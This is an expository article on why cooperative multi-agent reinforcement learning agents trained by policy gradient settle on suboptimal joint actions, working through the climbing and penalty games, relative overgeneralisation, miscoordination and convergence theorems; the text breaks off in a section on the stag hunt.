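# Why cooperative agents trained by policy gradient settle on a suboptimal joint action

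## Cooperative games, policy gradients and two coordination failures

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, act in one environment and learn by trial and error to raise a shared reward. Typically, the agents are robots that map a building together or game characters that fight a common enemy. A method that works for a single agent often fails to bring the team to its best plan, even though the agents' interests don't conflict. The agents settle on a combination of actions that yields a far lower reward than the best one, and no agent can then raise the reward by changing only its own behaviour.

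Policy gradient methods shift agents' behaviour in the direction that raises expected reward. Cooperative agents trained this way can miss the best combination of actions for three reasons. The direction that raises expected reward can lead away from the best combination. Agents that all run the same policy may be unable to carry out that combination at all. And because agents estimate the direction from a limited number of trials, chance errors can lead them away from the best combination even when the true direction leads toward it. More trials reduce the chance errors but do not fix the other two problems.

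### One reward, two agents

In the smallest useful case, two agents, A and B, each choose one of two actions without seeing the other's choice. A picks a column of the payoff table, B picks a row, and both receive the number in that cell.

| | a0 | a1 |
|---|---|---|
| **b0** | 10 | 0 |
| **b1** | 0 | 5 |

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) begins with a game of this shape. A pair of choices such as (a0, b0) is a joint action. In a common-reward game, every agent receives the same reward for each joint action. Common-reward games are a type of no-conflict game, in which the agents agree on which joint policies are best but their rewards may otherwise differ. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) uses the stag hunt as its example of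 a no-conflict game. Two hunters get 4 each if both go for the stag and 2 each if both play safe. If they split, the one who plays safe gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The hunters rank the two mismatched outcomes differently, but both do best when they go for the stag together.

A policy gives each action a probability. When A and B draw their actions independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of the two individual probabilities, and the pair of policies is called a product policy. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its expected reward by changing only its own policy. In the table, (a0, b0) is a Nash equilibrium. So is (a1, b1), because the team's reward falls from 5 to 0 if only one agent switches.

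The best joint action in a common-reward game is always a Nash equilibrium, because neither agent can increase the reward by deviating. But a Nash equilibrium need not be the best joint action, so agents can settle on a suboptimal one. A central planner that chose for both agents would face an ordinary single-agent problem and choose the joint action with reward 10. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calls this reduction to a single-agent problem correct for the planner and "silently false for independent learners". It preserves the best achievable value but loses information about which of several best joint actions each agent will aim for.

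### The policy gradient in one state

Suppose agent A keeps one adjustable number θ(a) for each action a, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

π(a) = exp θ(a) / Σ exp θ(a′), with the sum running over all of A's actions a′.

Let Q(a) be the partner-averaged value of action a: the expected reward for playing a, averaged over what B currently does. Let J be the team's expected reward under both current policies. The derivative of J with respect to θ(a) is π(a)[Q(a) − J], so gradient ascent with step size η gives the update

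θ(a) ← θ(a) + η · π(a) · [Q(a) − J].

Agent A raises the probability of each action whose value, averaged over its partner's policy, is above A's current average value, and lowers the probability of the rest. Agent B applies the same rule to its own action values.

If both agents in the small game start by choosing at random, Q(a0) is 5, Q(a1) is 2.5 and J is 3.75. A's update raises θ(a0) by 0.625η and lowers θ(a1) by the same amount, which moves A towards the better equilibrium. If the rewards stay the same but B starts by playing b0 only one time in five, Q(a0) falls to 2, Q(a1) rises to 4, and A's gradient points towards the worse equilibrium. A joint policy's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which learning ends at that joint policy.

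The update for an action is also proportional to its probability, π(a). Once an agent has nearly stopped using an action, the update is tiny, even if the action's value has since recovered. A team that has drifted away from a good joint action therefore returns to it slowly, if at all.

In practice, agents know neither Q(a) nor J. In REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, an agent acts, observes the reward, and multiplies it by the gradient of the log-probability of the action it took. The expected value of this product is the exact gradient, but an average over a few trials can differ from it considerably. To reduce this variance, most methods subtract a learned estimate of the expected reward from the observed reward. The critic learns this estimate, and the actor is the policy itself.

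### Independent policies and a shared policy

So far the agents have had independent policies, each with its own parameters and its own gradient. With a shared policy, also called parameter sharing, all agents use one set of parameters, and the gradient for each parameter sums the contributions of all the agents. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (2025) gives the general form of this gradient. In a one-state game with two agents, the bracket in the update becomes [Q_A(a) − J] + [Q_B(a) − J], where Q_A(a) and Q_B(a) are the values of action a in A's role and in B's.

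Agents usually share a network because every agent's experience then trains it, and it does not grow with the team. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites scalability and sample efficiency as reasons for sharing, and *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also cites sample efficiency. Both papers train value networks rather than using policy gradients, but sharing brings the same kind of benefit to policy-gradient methods. Sharing is common enough that PyMARL, a widely used code library for the field, originally assumed it. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) extended the library so that users could turn sharing off.

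When agents share a policy, any two that receive the same observation have the same action probabilities, so they cannot reliably take different actions. The standard fix is to give each agent its own index as an extra input, usually as a one-hot vector, which has a one in the agent's position and zeros elsewhere. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes this as the normal arrangement.

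Some practitioners are wary of sharing a policy even with the index. *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026) uses one network for a group of simulated vehicles and notes that this may restrict the parameter space and reduce performance somewhat, though no loss appeared in the simulations. In *CocoRNA* (2026), where several agents design an RNA molecule together, a shared policy did slightly worse than independent ones across six training runs per method. Those agents work on different sub-tasks, so one would expect sharing to hurt. Neither result is much evidence about games with heavy penalties for failed coordination.

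A centralised critic uses information from all agents during training, such as the full state of the environment, and so gives each actor a better estimate of expected reward than local observations allow. The actors still choose actions from their own observations and do not need the critic once training ends. The two standard algorithms both build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far a policy moves at each update. In independent PPO (IPPO), each agent's critic uses only that agent's observations, while multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) uses a centralised critic.

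### The climbing game and the penalty game

Two small games from Claus and Boutilier have served as test cases ever since, first for Q-learning, which learns the values of actions, and later for policy gradients. The climbing game has these rewards:

| | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **b1** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **b2** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is (a0, b0), with a reward of 11. The joint action (a1, b1) gives a reward of 7 and is also a Nash equilibrium, while (a2, b2) is not, because B would gain by switching from b2 to b1. The name fits because learners can climb from 5 at (a2, b2) to 6 when B switches to b1, then to 7 when A switches to a1. They stop there because reaching 11 requires both agents to switch at once, and if only one does, the team's reward is -30.

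The penalty game has an adjustable number k, which is zero or negative:

| | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b0** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **b1** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **b2** | k | 0 | 10 |

Two joint actions, (a0, b0) and (a2, b2), share the top reward of 10. The joint action (a1, b1) is a Nash equilibrium worth only 2, but an agent that plays the middle action never gets less than 0. The miscoordination penalty k is the reward the team gets when the two agents aim for different top-reward joint actions. The −30 cells are the equivalent penalty in the climbing game.

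Later papers print the games with rows or columns in a different order. In the versions of the penalty game used by Papoudakis et al. and Christianos et al., k appears where the 10s appear above, so the two good joint actions pair one agent's first action with the other's third. This only relabels the actions for independent policies, but it changes the problem for a shared policy without an agent index, because the agents must now choose different actions to reach a good joint action. Comparing results on "the penalty game" therefore requires knowing which table was used and whether the agents shared parameters.

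### Two ways to fail

Miscoordination occurs when each agent chooses an action that belongs to some good joint action, but the combination they choose is not a good one. It arises when two or more equilibria are equally good and the agents have no way to settle on the same one. In the penalty game, suppose both agents rarely play the middle action and split their choices evenly between the outer two. Playing (a0, b0) half the time and (a2, b2) the other half would always give a reward of 10, but a product policy cannot do that because each agent draws its action independently. Each corner of the table therefore has a probability of about a quarter, including the two where the reward is k, and the average reward is about (10 + k)/2.

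With k at 0 that average is 5, half the team's best payoff, but the tie breaks easily. As soon as B leans slightly towards b0, a0 becomes the better choice for A, and each agent's shift reinforces the other's until the team settles on one of the two good equilibria. With k at −100 the average is −45. The middle action yields 0 against such a partner, so if the agents have not settled on one good equilibrium, the gradient draws them away from both and back towards the middle.

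In relative overgeneralisation, agents learn to prefer a worse equilibrium because its actions do better on average against partners whose policies have not settled. The penalty game with k = −100 shows this from the first step. Against a partner that picks at random, a0 and a2 average −30, while a1 averages two thirds. Both agents shift towards their middle action, each shift makes the middle action a better reply for the other, and they end at (a1, b1) with a reward of 2. For each agent, the middle action was the right choice against the partner it actually had.

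Each failure can occur without the other. When k = 0, the penalty game has two equal optima, but the outer actions are also better on average than the middle one, so miscoordination is the only risk. The climbing game has a single best joint action, so the agents have no tie to break and the risk is relative overgeneralisation.

Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, put the second failure into a formula. Take one agent's part in the best joint action and its part in a worse equilibrium, and add up the rewards for each over all the partner's possible actions. Relative overgeneralisation threatens when the second sum is larger. Their example contains no negative rewards at all:

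| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| **c** | 0 | 6 | 7 |

The best joint action is (a, a), but a averages 3.3 against a random partner and c averages 4.3, so learners that compare actions by their average reward tend towards (c, c). Penalties make the problem worse, but it can occur without them if the reward is low when one agent switches away from a good joint action and decent when one agent switches away from a worse one.

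Wei and Luke also state that the failure needs at least three actions per agent. A short calculation confirms this for common rewards and partners that choose uniformly at random. Suppose a two-action game has equilibria worth x and y, with x > y, and mismatches worth p and q. One agent is drawn to the worse equilibrium if q + y > x + p, and the other if p + y > x + q. Adding the two inequalities gives y > x, a contradiction, so at most one agent can be drawn away from the better equilibrium. In the stag hunt, both agents can be drawn away with only two actions because the rewards are not common. When the hunters' choices differ, the one who plays safe collects 3 and the other gets nothing.

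### Where the term came from, and its rivals

The phrase "relative overgeneralisation" comes from evolutionary computation. A cooperative coevolutionary algorithm splits a problem into parts and evolves a separate population of candidate solutions for each part. To score a candidate, the algorithm combines it with candidates from the other populations and evaluates the whole. A candidate's fitness therefore depends on the candidates it is combined with, much as an agent's reward depends on its partner.

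Wiegand (2003), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*, concluded that these algorithms do not, in general, find the best combination of parts. Broad, mediocre peaks draw the populations away from tall, narrow ones, which the dissertation calls a "rule of the mass". It defines relative overgeneralisation as the attraction of populations to regions with "many strategies that perform well relative to the interacting partner". Wiegand expected this drift "even with perfect information, infinite population sizes, and no probabilistic noise", so it does not depend on sampling error. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* calls the winners "jacks-of-all-trades" that do reasonably well with an average collaborator.

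Liviu Panait and Sean Luke developed the idea further, first looking for ways to correct the algorithm. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of a Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithm Biased for Optimization*, they and Wiegand tested versions biased towards the ideal collaborator. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013) extended the work to learning agents in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, first issued as a report in 2005, which treated coevolution and reinforcement learning as two cases of the same difficulty. One of their test problems has a broad peak of height 950 and a much steeper one of height 1,050. When the algorithm scored each candidate with a single collaborator, it finished at 960 on average, close to the height of the lower peak. In *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners*, Panait, Tuyls and Luke (2008) modelled coevolution and multi-agent Q-learning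 with differential equations, which they used to map the basins of attraction of good and bad solutions. By 2016, the term had become a standard name for a failure of learning agents, though Wei and Luke remarked that year that the field had paid it little attention, perhaps because its usual test problems had so few actions.

Other authors were meanwhile naming much the same things.

| Authors | Equally good equilibria, no way to pick the same one | A good joint action hidden by bad outcomes |
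|---|---|---|
| Wei and Luke | miscoordination | relative overgeneralisation |
| Fulda and Ventura | equilibrium selection problem | action shadowing |
| Matignon and colleagues | Pareto-selection problem | shadowed equilibrium |

The names in the last column differ slightly in meaning. In *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, Fulda and Ventura use "action shadowing" for cases where a potentially superior action appears worse than another because the agent keeps values only for its own actions, while the reward depends on everyone's. Wei and Luke treat relative overgeneralisation as a special case of action shadowing.

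*Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) bases its definition on worst cases, while the other definitions use averages. A joint policy shadows an equilibrium if the worst unilateral deviation from the equilibrium gives a lower reward than the worst unilateral deviation from that policy. In the climbing game, a unilateral deviation from (a0, b0) or (a1, b1) can bring the reward down to −30, while one from (a2, b2) never brings it below 0. So (a2, b2) shadows both equilibria, though it is not an equilibrium itself.

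An action can have a lower worst-case payoff than another but a higher average. In the penalty game with k at −5, the middle equilibrium shadows the two good ones, because the worst payoff is −5 for an outer action and 0 for the middle one. Against a random partner, however, the outer actions average 1.7 and the middle one 0.7, so the first gradient step moves toward the outer actions. The average predicts what a policy gradient will do better than the worst case does, because the average appears in the update.

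The term "relative overgeneralisation" is also now used more loosely. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as agents "adapting too cautiously to noisy or misaligned partner behavior". This fairly describes what an observer sees, but it combines noise with the effect of averaging, whereas in Wiegand's account averaging alone was enough to cause the problem.

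## How a partner's random play lowers the value of the best action

Agent A's gradient compares actions only by their average reward over the partner's choices. In the climbing game, against a partner that picks uniformly at random, a0 gives a reward of 11, −30 or 0, which averages −6.33. A's expected update would be the same if a0 gave −6.33 every time, so the update does not reflect that a0 is part of the best joint action.

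The same holds in games with many states. In *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) write each agent's gradient in terms of an action's advantage. The advantage is how much better the action does than the agent's current policy, averaged over the other agents' current behavior. An improvement that requires two agents to change their actions together does not appear in either agent's average.

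### The climb from uniform play

If both agents start the climbing game by choosing actions uniformly at random, the team's expected reward J is −3.44. The softmax update from the previous section then gives the following first step.

| Action | Average over the partner's actions | Value | Change in θ, as a multiple of η |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | (11 − 30 + 0)/3 | −6.33 | −0.96 |
| a1 | (−30 + 7 + 0)/3 | −7.67 | −1.41 |
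| a2 | (0 + 6 + 5)/3 | 3.67 | +2.37 |
| b0 | (11 − 30 + 0)/3 | −6.33 | −0.96 |
| b1 | (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 | −5.67 | −0.74 |
| b2 | (0 + 0 + 5)/3 | 1.67 | +1.70 |

Both agents move towards (a2, b2), which gives a reward of 5. With a step size of 0.2, the probability of the best joint action, (a0, b0), falls from 11% to 7% after one update and to 3.5% after two.

If B switches from b2 to b1 at (a2, b2), the reward is 6 when A plays a2 but −30 when A still plays a0. If A mixes only a0 and a2, b1 has a higher expected reward than b2 when A plays a0 less than one time in 31. So A must almost stop playing a0, its half of the best joint action, before B gains by switching to b1. Later, once B has dropped b0 and mixes only b1 and b2, a1 has a higher expected reward than a2 when B plays b1 more than five times in six. The agents then reach (a1, b1), the equilibrium with a reward of 7, and stay there.

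Claus and Boutilier observed a pair of Q-learners following this path, and *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2018) describes the same path for any learners that rank actions by average reward. But in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024), actor-critic agents trained on the game ended at (a2, b2). Exact gradient ascent would not stop there, since B can still gain one unit. A likely explanation is that training ended before the agents could get further. Progress is slow at this stage because the gain is small and the update shrinks with the probability of the action that needs to become more likely.

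Getting from (a1, b1) to the best joint action is much harder than getting to (a1, b1). Suppose B plays b0 with probability q and b1 otherwise. A's three values are then

Q(a0) = 41q − 30, Q(a1) = 7 − 37q, Q(a2) = 6 − 6q.

Action a0 has a higher expected payoff than a1 once q, the probability that B plays b0, passes 37/78, or about 47%. But a2 beats both while q is between about 3% and 77%, so a0 is A's best action only when q is above about 77%. B has no reason to start playing b0 as long as A plays a1, because B gets −30 for that combination.

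### How large a penalty it takes

In the penalty game, when the partner picks at random, each outer action has an average payoff of (10 + k)/3 and the middle action has an average payoff of 2/3. The middle action has the highest average when k < −8 (from 10 + k < 2). At k = −8 all three averages are equal, so the gradient is zero. When k is between −8 and 0, the first gradient step moves the policy towards the outer actions.

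The threshold depends on the partner's policy. Suppose B plays each outer action with probability s and the middle one with probability 1 − 2s. A's outer actions are then worth s(10 + k) each, and its middle action is worth 2(1 − 2s). When k is below −10, the outer actions have negative value and the middle action never does, so the outer actions are worse for A however rarely B plays the middle one. A can gain from an outer action only if B plays one outer action more often than the other.

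A harsher penalty demands a stronger lean. If B plays its middle action a third of the time, a0 matches A's middle action at these policies:

| Penalty k | Probability of b0 | Probability of b2 |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 33% | 33% |
| −20 | 47% | 20% |
| −100 | 61% | 5% |

At k = −100, a0 is worth playing only if B almost never plays b2. A larger penalty means a partner must choose its action more consistently before an agent benefits from coordinating with it, even though the reward for success stays at 10.

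The result also depends on which actions expose the team to the penalty. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which two agents get 3 if both take a risky action, −6 if only one does and nothing if neither does. The risky action is the better choice if the partner takes it more than 40% of the time. A partner choosing randomly among three actions takes it only 33% of the time, so both agents move away from it. With a reward of G for success and a penalty of P for a mismatch, the threshold in this kind of game is P/(G + 2P). It stays below one half however large P becomes, because an agent that plays safe still receives the penalty when its partner takes the risk.

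If a safe action gave a reward of 0 whatever the partner did, the threshold would be P/(G + P). This threshold is 67% for the same numbers and approaches 100% as the penalty grows. A fully safe alternative therefore makes the best joint action harder to reach.

### Each retreat encourages the next

So far the partner's policy has been fixed. In training, both agents update at once, and each update changes the averages the other agent will use next. Zhang and colleagues describe a game small enough to work through this by hand. Two agents each choose between actions a and b. They get 2 if both play a, 1 if both play b, and 0 otherwise. If the partner plays a with probability q, then a is worth 2q and b is worth 1 − q, so a is better only when q is above one third.

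If both agents start with a 30% chance of playing a, then a is worth 0.6 and b is worth 0.7, so both become slightly less likely to play a. When the chance has dropped to 20%, the values are 0.4 and 0.8. At 10%, they are 0.2 and 0.9. As each agent plays a less often, a becomes less valuable to the other, and the gap in value that drives the next change grows from 0.1 to 0.7. If both agents had started at 40%, the same feedback would have led them to the better outcome.

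The climbing game is slightly different, because A also becomes less likely to incur the penalty as B shifts its probability to b2. The value of a0 therefore rises from −6.33 towards 0. But the chance of getting 11 disappears and the value of a2 rises towards 5, so a0 remains worse than a2. The same thing happens to the outer actions of the penalty game when k is −100. Their values rise from −30 towards 0 as the partner settles on the middle action, which by then is worth 2.

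### One learner over joint actions

A central learner that chooses for both agents can keep a separate probability for each joint action. In the climbing game it has nine probabilities, and its expected reward is linear in them: the sum of each probability times the reward for that joint action. Moving any amount of probability to (a0, b0) from another joint action raises the expected reward, wherever the learner starts. If all the probability is on (a1, b1) and the learner moves a share w of it to (a0, b0), the expected reward is 7 + 4w, which rises from 7 to 11 as w goes from 0 to 1.

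Independent agents cannot follow that line. Suppose each plays its first action with probability p and its second with probability 1 − p. They then mismatch with probability 2p(1 − p), and the expected reward is

11p² − 60p(1 − p) + 7(1 − p)² = 78p² − 74p + 7.

The expected reward starts at 7, falls to −10.6 when p is about 47%, and does not return to 7 until p is about 95%. Both ends of the path are product policies, so independent policies can represent the best joint action, but they cannot represent the mixtures in between in which the agents' actions always match. Expected reward is linear in each agent's own probabilities when the partner's are fixed, but the dip appears when both change because their probabilities are multiplied.

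Linearity alone does not guarantee that the central learner finds the best joint action, because a softmax learner adjusts θ rather than the probabilities. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that expected reward need not be concave in θ, even for one learner in one state. They nevertheless prove that a single softmax learner with exact gradients converges to the best action from any start. From a uniform start, the probability of the best action only rises, and with K actions and rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall in expected reward after t updates is at most 5K²/t. Learning can be very slow if the best action starts with a tiny probability, because the gradient shrinks along with that probability. The learner still eventually converges to the best action, whereas independent agents at (a1, b1) do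 not.

The proof requires a separate θ for every action. Two independent softmax policies are equivalent to one softmax policy over joint actions in which the number for (a, b) is always θ(a) + θ(b), so the climbing game has only six adjustable numbers for nine joint actions. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) studies single learners under similar restrictions and includes a three-action example in which the learner can miss the best action from some starting points. The trap can therefore appear even with a single agent, whenever raising the probability of one option forces changes in the probabilities of others.

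This also explains why it doesn't help to compute both agents' gradients together. With separate parameters, the gradient of the team's reward is just A's gradient and B's gradient joined into one vector. The central learner avoids the problem because it can adjust the probability of each joint action separately, but ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions to learn over.

A centralised critic is a much less demanding way to use joint information, but it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Lyu and colleagues prove this for a critic that has learned the correct value of every joint action, given the agents' histories. In the climbing game, such a critic can hold the whole payoff table, including the payoff of 11. A's gradient still weights each entry by how often B plays the corresponding action, so the weighted sums are the same averages of −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Over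 50 runs per method, agents with centralised critics and agents with their own critics settled on the suboptimal outcome, while a central controller always found (a0, b0).

Lyu and colleagues also prove that, once the critics are accurate, gradient estimates from a centralised critic vary at least as much from sample to sample as those from individual critics. The reward a centralised critic assigns to A's action varies with B's choice, whereas an individual critic has already averaged over B's choices. This extra noise does not change the average direction of the gradient, so removing it would not lead the agents to (a0, b0).

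Claus and Boutilier had found much the same with Q-learning. Their "joint action learners" kept a value for every joint action but did not do much better than agents that kept values only for their own actions. Before choosing an action, the joint action learners averaged the joint values over their beliefs about what the partner would do, which discarded most of the information in those values.

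### Broad and narrow peaks

In *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning*, Wei, Wicke and colleagues (2018) extend the analysis to continuous actions, such as a steering angle or a motor force. The payoff table becomes a surface, and the sum over the partner's actions becomes an integral. The values that scale each agent's gradient are still averages over the partner's policy. They argue that a broad, low peak can therefore draw agents away from a narrow, high one.

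Their test game has two agents, each of which picks one number. *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets it out with actions x and y between −10 and 10. Both agents receive the larger of

f₁ = −0.8[((x + 5)/3)² + ((y + 5)/3)²] and f₂ = 10 − (x − 5)² − (y − 5)².

The first formula gives a peak of height 0 at (−5, −5), and the second gives a peak of height 10 at (5, 5). If one agent moves three units away from the peak, the team's reward falls by 0.8 at the low peak and by 9 at the high peak.

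At (0, 0) the first formula gives the larger value, and its slope points both agents towards −5. A would be pointed towards −5 even if B already played 5, because (0, 5), where the reward is −11.1, is still on the slope of the low peak. A would have to get past about 0.4 on its own before the gradient pointed towards 5. Wei and colleagues write that the gradient points to the worse solution "over almost all the joint-action space". With these bounds, the share calculated from the formulas is about four fifths.

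Against a partner that picks uniformly between −10 and 10, the action 5 has an average reward of about −3.9 and the action −5 about −5.2, so an agent that compared the two directly would choose 5, the higher peak. Gradient learners instead start with policies concentrated in one region and follow the slope there. In this version of the game, they fail because they search locally and a valley separates the two peaks. This is a narrower claim than the usual definition of relative overgeneralisation, in which the worse action has the higher average reward against arbitrary partner play.

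Wei and colleagues trained agents on this game with MADDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions that gives each agent a centralised critic. The agents never reached the high peak in 50 runs. MADDPG updates each agent's policy using partner actions from a replay buffer of past experience. Wei and colleagues describe this as another way of averaging over the partner's actions. They proposed soft Q-learning as a remedy.

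Gradient learners can get stuck even without a broad rival peak. *FACMAC* (2020) uses a landscape in which reward rises along a narrow diagonal path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and falls gently everywhere else. From the origin, either agent loses by moving alone, but both gain by moving along the path together. MADDPG got stuck early in training, but it reached the far end of the path when the researchers replaced its update with one computed for all agents together. They credit this partly to optimising over joint actions. However, if the critic is smooth and the agents have separate parameters, the joint gradient at a given joint action is the agents' individual gradients concatenated. The new update also replaced old partner actions from the replay buffer with the partners' current ones, which can change the update's direction even when the agents share no parameters.

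## Where gradient ascent ends and how often random starts succeed

In the climbing game, two agents that start from uniform play and follow their exact gradients end at a reward of 7 instead of 11. Beyond this one game and starting point, several theorems describe the joint policies at which gradient ascent can end when the agents' policies are independent. For games with two agents and two actions each, a short calculation also gives the share of starting policies that lead to the best joint policy.

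### What the theorems guarantee

Peshkin, Kim and colleagues (2000), in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, proved that every strict Nash equilibrium of a common-reward game is a local optimum for gradient ascent. An equilibrium is strict if the reward falls whenever one agent deviates alone. A local optimum is a joint policy that no small change improves, even if both agents change at once.

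The theorem covers bad equilibria as well as good ones. At (a1, b1) in the climbing game, for example, the expected reward falls from 7 to about 6.27 if each agent shifts 1% of its probability to its first action, because a mismatch is far more likely than both agents switching. Any small shift away from a strict equilibrium in which the agents don't randomise lowers the reward, so gradient ascent that comes close enough to one stays there.

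Peshkin and colleagues also showed that some local optima are not Nash equilibria, because the reward can have two separate peaks as one agent changes its own parameters. An agent on the lower peak gains nothing from small changes, though it would gain by moving to the higher peak. This can't happen in a one-state game whose agents adjust their action probabilities directly, since expected reward is then linear in each agent's own probabilities. It can happen when agents act over many steps with limited memory or limited observations.

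Gradient ascent leaves an equilibrium more easily when it is not strict. In a small game that Peshkin and colleagues tested, agent A first chooses between a safe branch worth 5 and a risky branch. On the risky branch, each agent picks one of two actions, and the team gets 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. If B would pick its first action between 25% and 75% of the time, A does at least as well on the safe branch, and B can't affect the reward while A stays there. Any pair of policies in which A always chooses the safe branch and B stays within that range is therefore a Nash equilibrium. In a sample run, the agents approached one of these equilibria and then moved away, and all ten runs ended close to 10. Softmax policies never give an action a probability of exactly zero, so A still entered the risky branch occasionally, and B still gained by committing to one action.

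*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proved that policy gradient comes close to a Nash equilibrium from any start. The theorem applies to games with many states that have a potential, a function that changes by the same amount as an agent's expected reward when only that agent changes its policy. In common-reward games, the potential is the shared expected reward. The theorem assumes that every agent observes the full state and adjusts its action probabilities directly.

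Gradient ascent reaches a δ-approximate Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent could gain more than δ by changing its policy alone, at least once within a number of steps proportional to 1/δ². When agents estimate their gradients from samples, the bound becomes proportional to 1/δ⁶, so making δ ten times smaller multiplies the bound by a million.

"Global convergence" in the title means convergence from every start, not convergence to the global optimum. The proof uses the fact that an agent with a nearly zero gradient is close to its best reply to the other agents. For a single learner, this would mean that its policy is close to the best possible. With several learners, it means only that no agent can gain much by changing its own policy while its partners keep theirs, and Leonardos and colleagues note that learning need not reach the maximum of the potential. At (a1, b1)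 in the climbing game, neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone, so this joint policy meets the guarantee exactly, even though the team's reward is 4 units below the optimum.

Without full observation, a zero gradient does not even guarantee a Nash equilibrium. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, only one agent has a choice, and it can't see whether the environment is in its left, middle or right state. The team gets a reward of 1 per step on the left or right and 0 in the middle. From the middle, choosing "left" or "right" moves the environment to that side. Repeating that choice keeps it there, and making the other choice returns it to the middle. If the agent picks each action half the time, the average reward is 2/3 and the gradient is zero by symmetry. This is not an equilibrium, because picking one action only a quarter of the time would raise the average to 10/13, or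 about 0.77. The example shows a limit on what one can prove, but agents are unlikely to get stuck there in practice, because the half-and-half policy is the lowest point of the reward curve and the slightest imbalance restarts learning.

### Whole regions of starts that fail

A bad end point would matter little if only a few special starting policies led to it. Ye, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework*, proved that the problem can be much wider. By their Theorem 4.1, there are tasks in which policy gradient with a small enough step size converges to a suboptimal policy from every start in a region of positive volume. If agents draw their starting policies at random from the whole space, they then have a positive chance of failing. Their illustration is a common-reward game:

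| | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b0** | 10 | −30 | −30 |
| **b1** | −30 | 5 | −30 |
| **b2** | −30 | −30 | 1 |

All three joint actions on the diagonal are strict equilibria, and the table gives a rough estimate of which starting points lead to the two worse ones. If B plays its actions with probabilities q0, q1 and q2, A's three actions have expected rewards of 40q0 − 30, 35q1 − 30 and 31q2 − 30. A's middle action is therefore its best reply whenever B plays b1 more than 8/15 of the time (53%), however B divides the rest. If both agents start above that threshold, each keeps raising the probability of its middle action, and they end at a reward of 5. For the last action the threshold is 40/71 (56%), and two agents that start above it end at a reward of 1.

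If each agent draws its starting policy uniformly at random, these two regions contain 4.7% and 3.6% of all starts. The full basins are larger, because agents can also reach either equilibrium from outside these regions.

Ye and colleagues prove the theorem with a different game, which has rewards 1, 2, 3 and so on along the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so the result doesn't depend on penalties. With n actions per agent, that game has n − 1 suboptimal equilibria, each with its own region of bad starts. The proof assumes that the agents' parameters can represent every product policy exactly, including deterministic ones. Softmax policies with finite parameters can't represent deterministic policies, because they give every action a nonzero probability.

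Zhang and colleagues give another example, this one with softmax policies. Each of two agents moves between states A, B and C. In A, an agent can stay and collect a reward of 1 per step, or leave for B, where it collects nothing. If both agents are in B, each has a 90% chance of moving to C, where it collects 10 and usually returns to A on the next step. An agent alone in B usually has to wait.

The team averages about 6.18 per step if both agents always choose to leave A and about 1.87 if both always choose to stay. But when both nearly always stay, an agent that leaves more often mostly waits alone, and the average reward falls. Zhang and colleagues prove that if both agents start with a low enough probability of leaving, exact softmax gradients drive that probability to zero. Their proof doesn't specify how low these starting probabilities must be. No reward is negative, as in the proof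 by Ye and colleagues. The agents fail because the first one to change its behaviour gives up a reward and gets nothing in return until the other changes too.

### A bound for the stag hunt

The stag hunt is small enough to measure such regions exactly. In its general form, each hunter receives the following payoff, with a > b ≥ d > c:

| | Partner plays stag | Partner plays hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter plays stag** | a | c |
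| **Hunter plays hare** | b | d |

A hunter who plays stag alone gets c, which can be very low. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, studied hunters who adjust their probabilities of playing stag, θ₁ and θ₂, by gradient ascent. A hunter gains a − b by matching a partner who plays stag, and d − c by matching a partner who plays hare. Let ε be the ratio of the first gain to the second, so that a − b = ε(d − c), and suppose ε is between 0 and 1. A harsher penalty (a lower c) makes ε smaller.

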